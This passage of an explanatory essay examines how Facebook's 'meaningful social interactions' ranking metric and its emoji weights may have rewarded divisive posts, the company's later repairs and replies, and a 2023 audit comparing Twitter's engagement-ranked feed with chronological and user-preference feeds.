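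Facebook received warnings from inside and outside the company. Before the launch, an employee asked on an internal message board whether weighting emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes would favour controversial posts. In autumn 2018 the head of BuzzFeed complained that its divisive posts were spreading while its other material struggled. BuzzFeed had a stake in the matter because it depended on Facebook for traffic, but a Facebook researcher found that links to its articles got more clicks when the comments were more negative. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

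Political parties also said that they had adapted. A Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. The estimate is the party's own, and blaming Facebook may have been convenient, but parties in several other countries made similar complaints. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but the conflict, rather than the new ranking, could explain much of that rise.

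If the parties' accounts are right, the metric changed the posts it was scoring. A comment may have been a fair sign of a meaningful exchange when people wrote mostly for their friends, and a worse one once publishers and parties wrote posts to provoke comments. Facebook would then have been using the metric outside the conditions in which it had checked it. This is an inference, because none of the reporting compares comments with meaningfulness before and after the change.

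#### The repairs and the company's reply

The first repairs were narrow. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares from people further down a chain of reshares to boost posts about politics and health. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. When employees proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was willing to test it, but the team's leader wrote in a memo, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This meant that a repair to the metric could be rejected for lowering it. Any effective repair would probably have done so, because MSI gave points for the interactions that the repair was meant to discourage.

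Facebook also cut the points for the angry reaction, from 5 at launch to 1.5 and then, in a change planned for October 2020, to zero. Its researchers had found that angry reactions were common on misinformation and toxic posts. The final choice was between 0 and 0.5, and employees discussed with the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. The same revision removed deleted and single-character comments from the metric.

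In the invented example, cutting the weight of the angry reaction removes only 30 of the provocative article's 334 points, because nearly all the rest come from comments. This shows why removing the most obviously bad component of a score may do little if a heavily weighted component rewards the same posts.

Facebook disputed much of the criticism. A spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed and were not caused by a ranking change. A spokeswoman told Metz that the 2018 change was no "sea change", since the ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares, and that the company regularly refined the formula. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that people exploit any optimisation in some way. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to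 comment on or share political posts. Backstrom explained that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Neither company has published a direct comparison between what its score favoured and what users wanted. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) makes that comparison for Twitter, without the company's involvement. At the time, Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for instance by replying or lingering for two minutes.

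The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed. Users then rated the tweets from both feeds in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see similar tweets, what emotions it expressed and, if it was political, how it made them feel about the other side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They could compare each user's ratings of the two feeds directly, though they did not randomly assign users to one feed or the other.

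The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological feed's ratings.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| User's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| User wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
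| User wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. But users rated it only slightly better overall, and worse for political tweets. A team that checked only the average rating would have seen a small improvement and missed the worse result for political tweets.

The audit compares a complete ranking system with no ranking, so it can't show which kind of engagement had too much weight, or whether a lower weight would have helped. It also covers only two weeks, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over up to three months, so the feelings that users reported after reading a tweet may not last.

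Milli and colleagues also tried using what users said they wanted as the score. From the roughly 20 tweets in both feeds, they kept the ten that each user rated highest. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated preferences are therefore also a flawed proxy, at least for someone whose goal includes a fair view of political opponents. They then used hostility to break ties between tweets that a user had rated equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side, though they tested it only on the same small pool of tweets.
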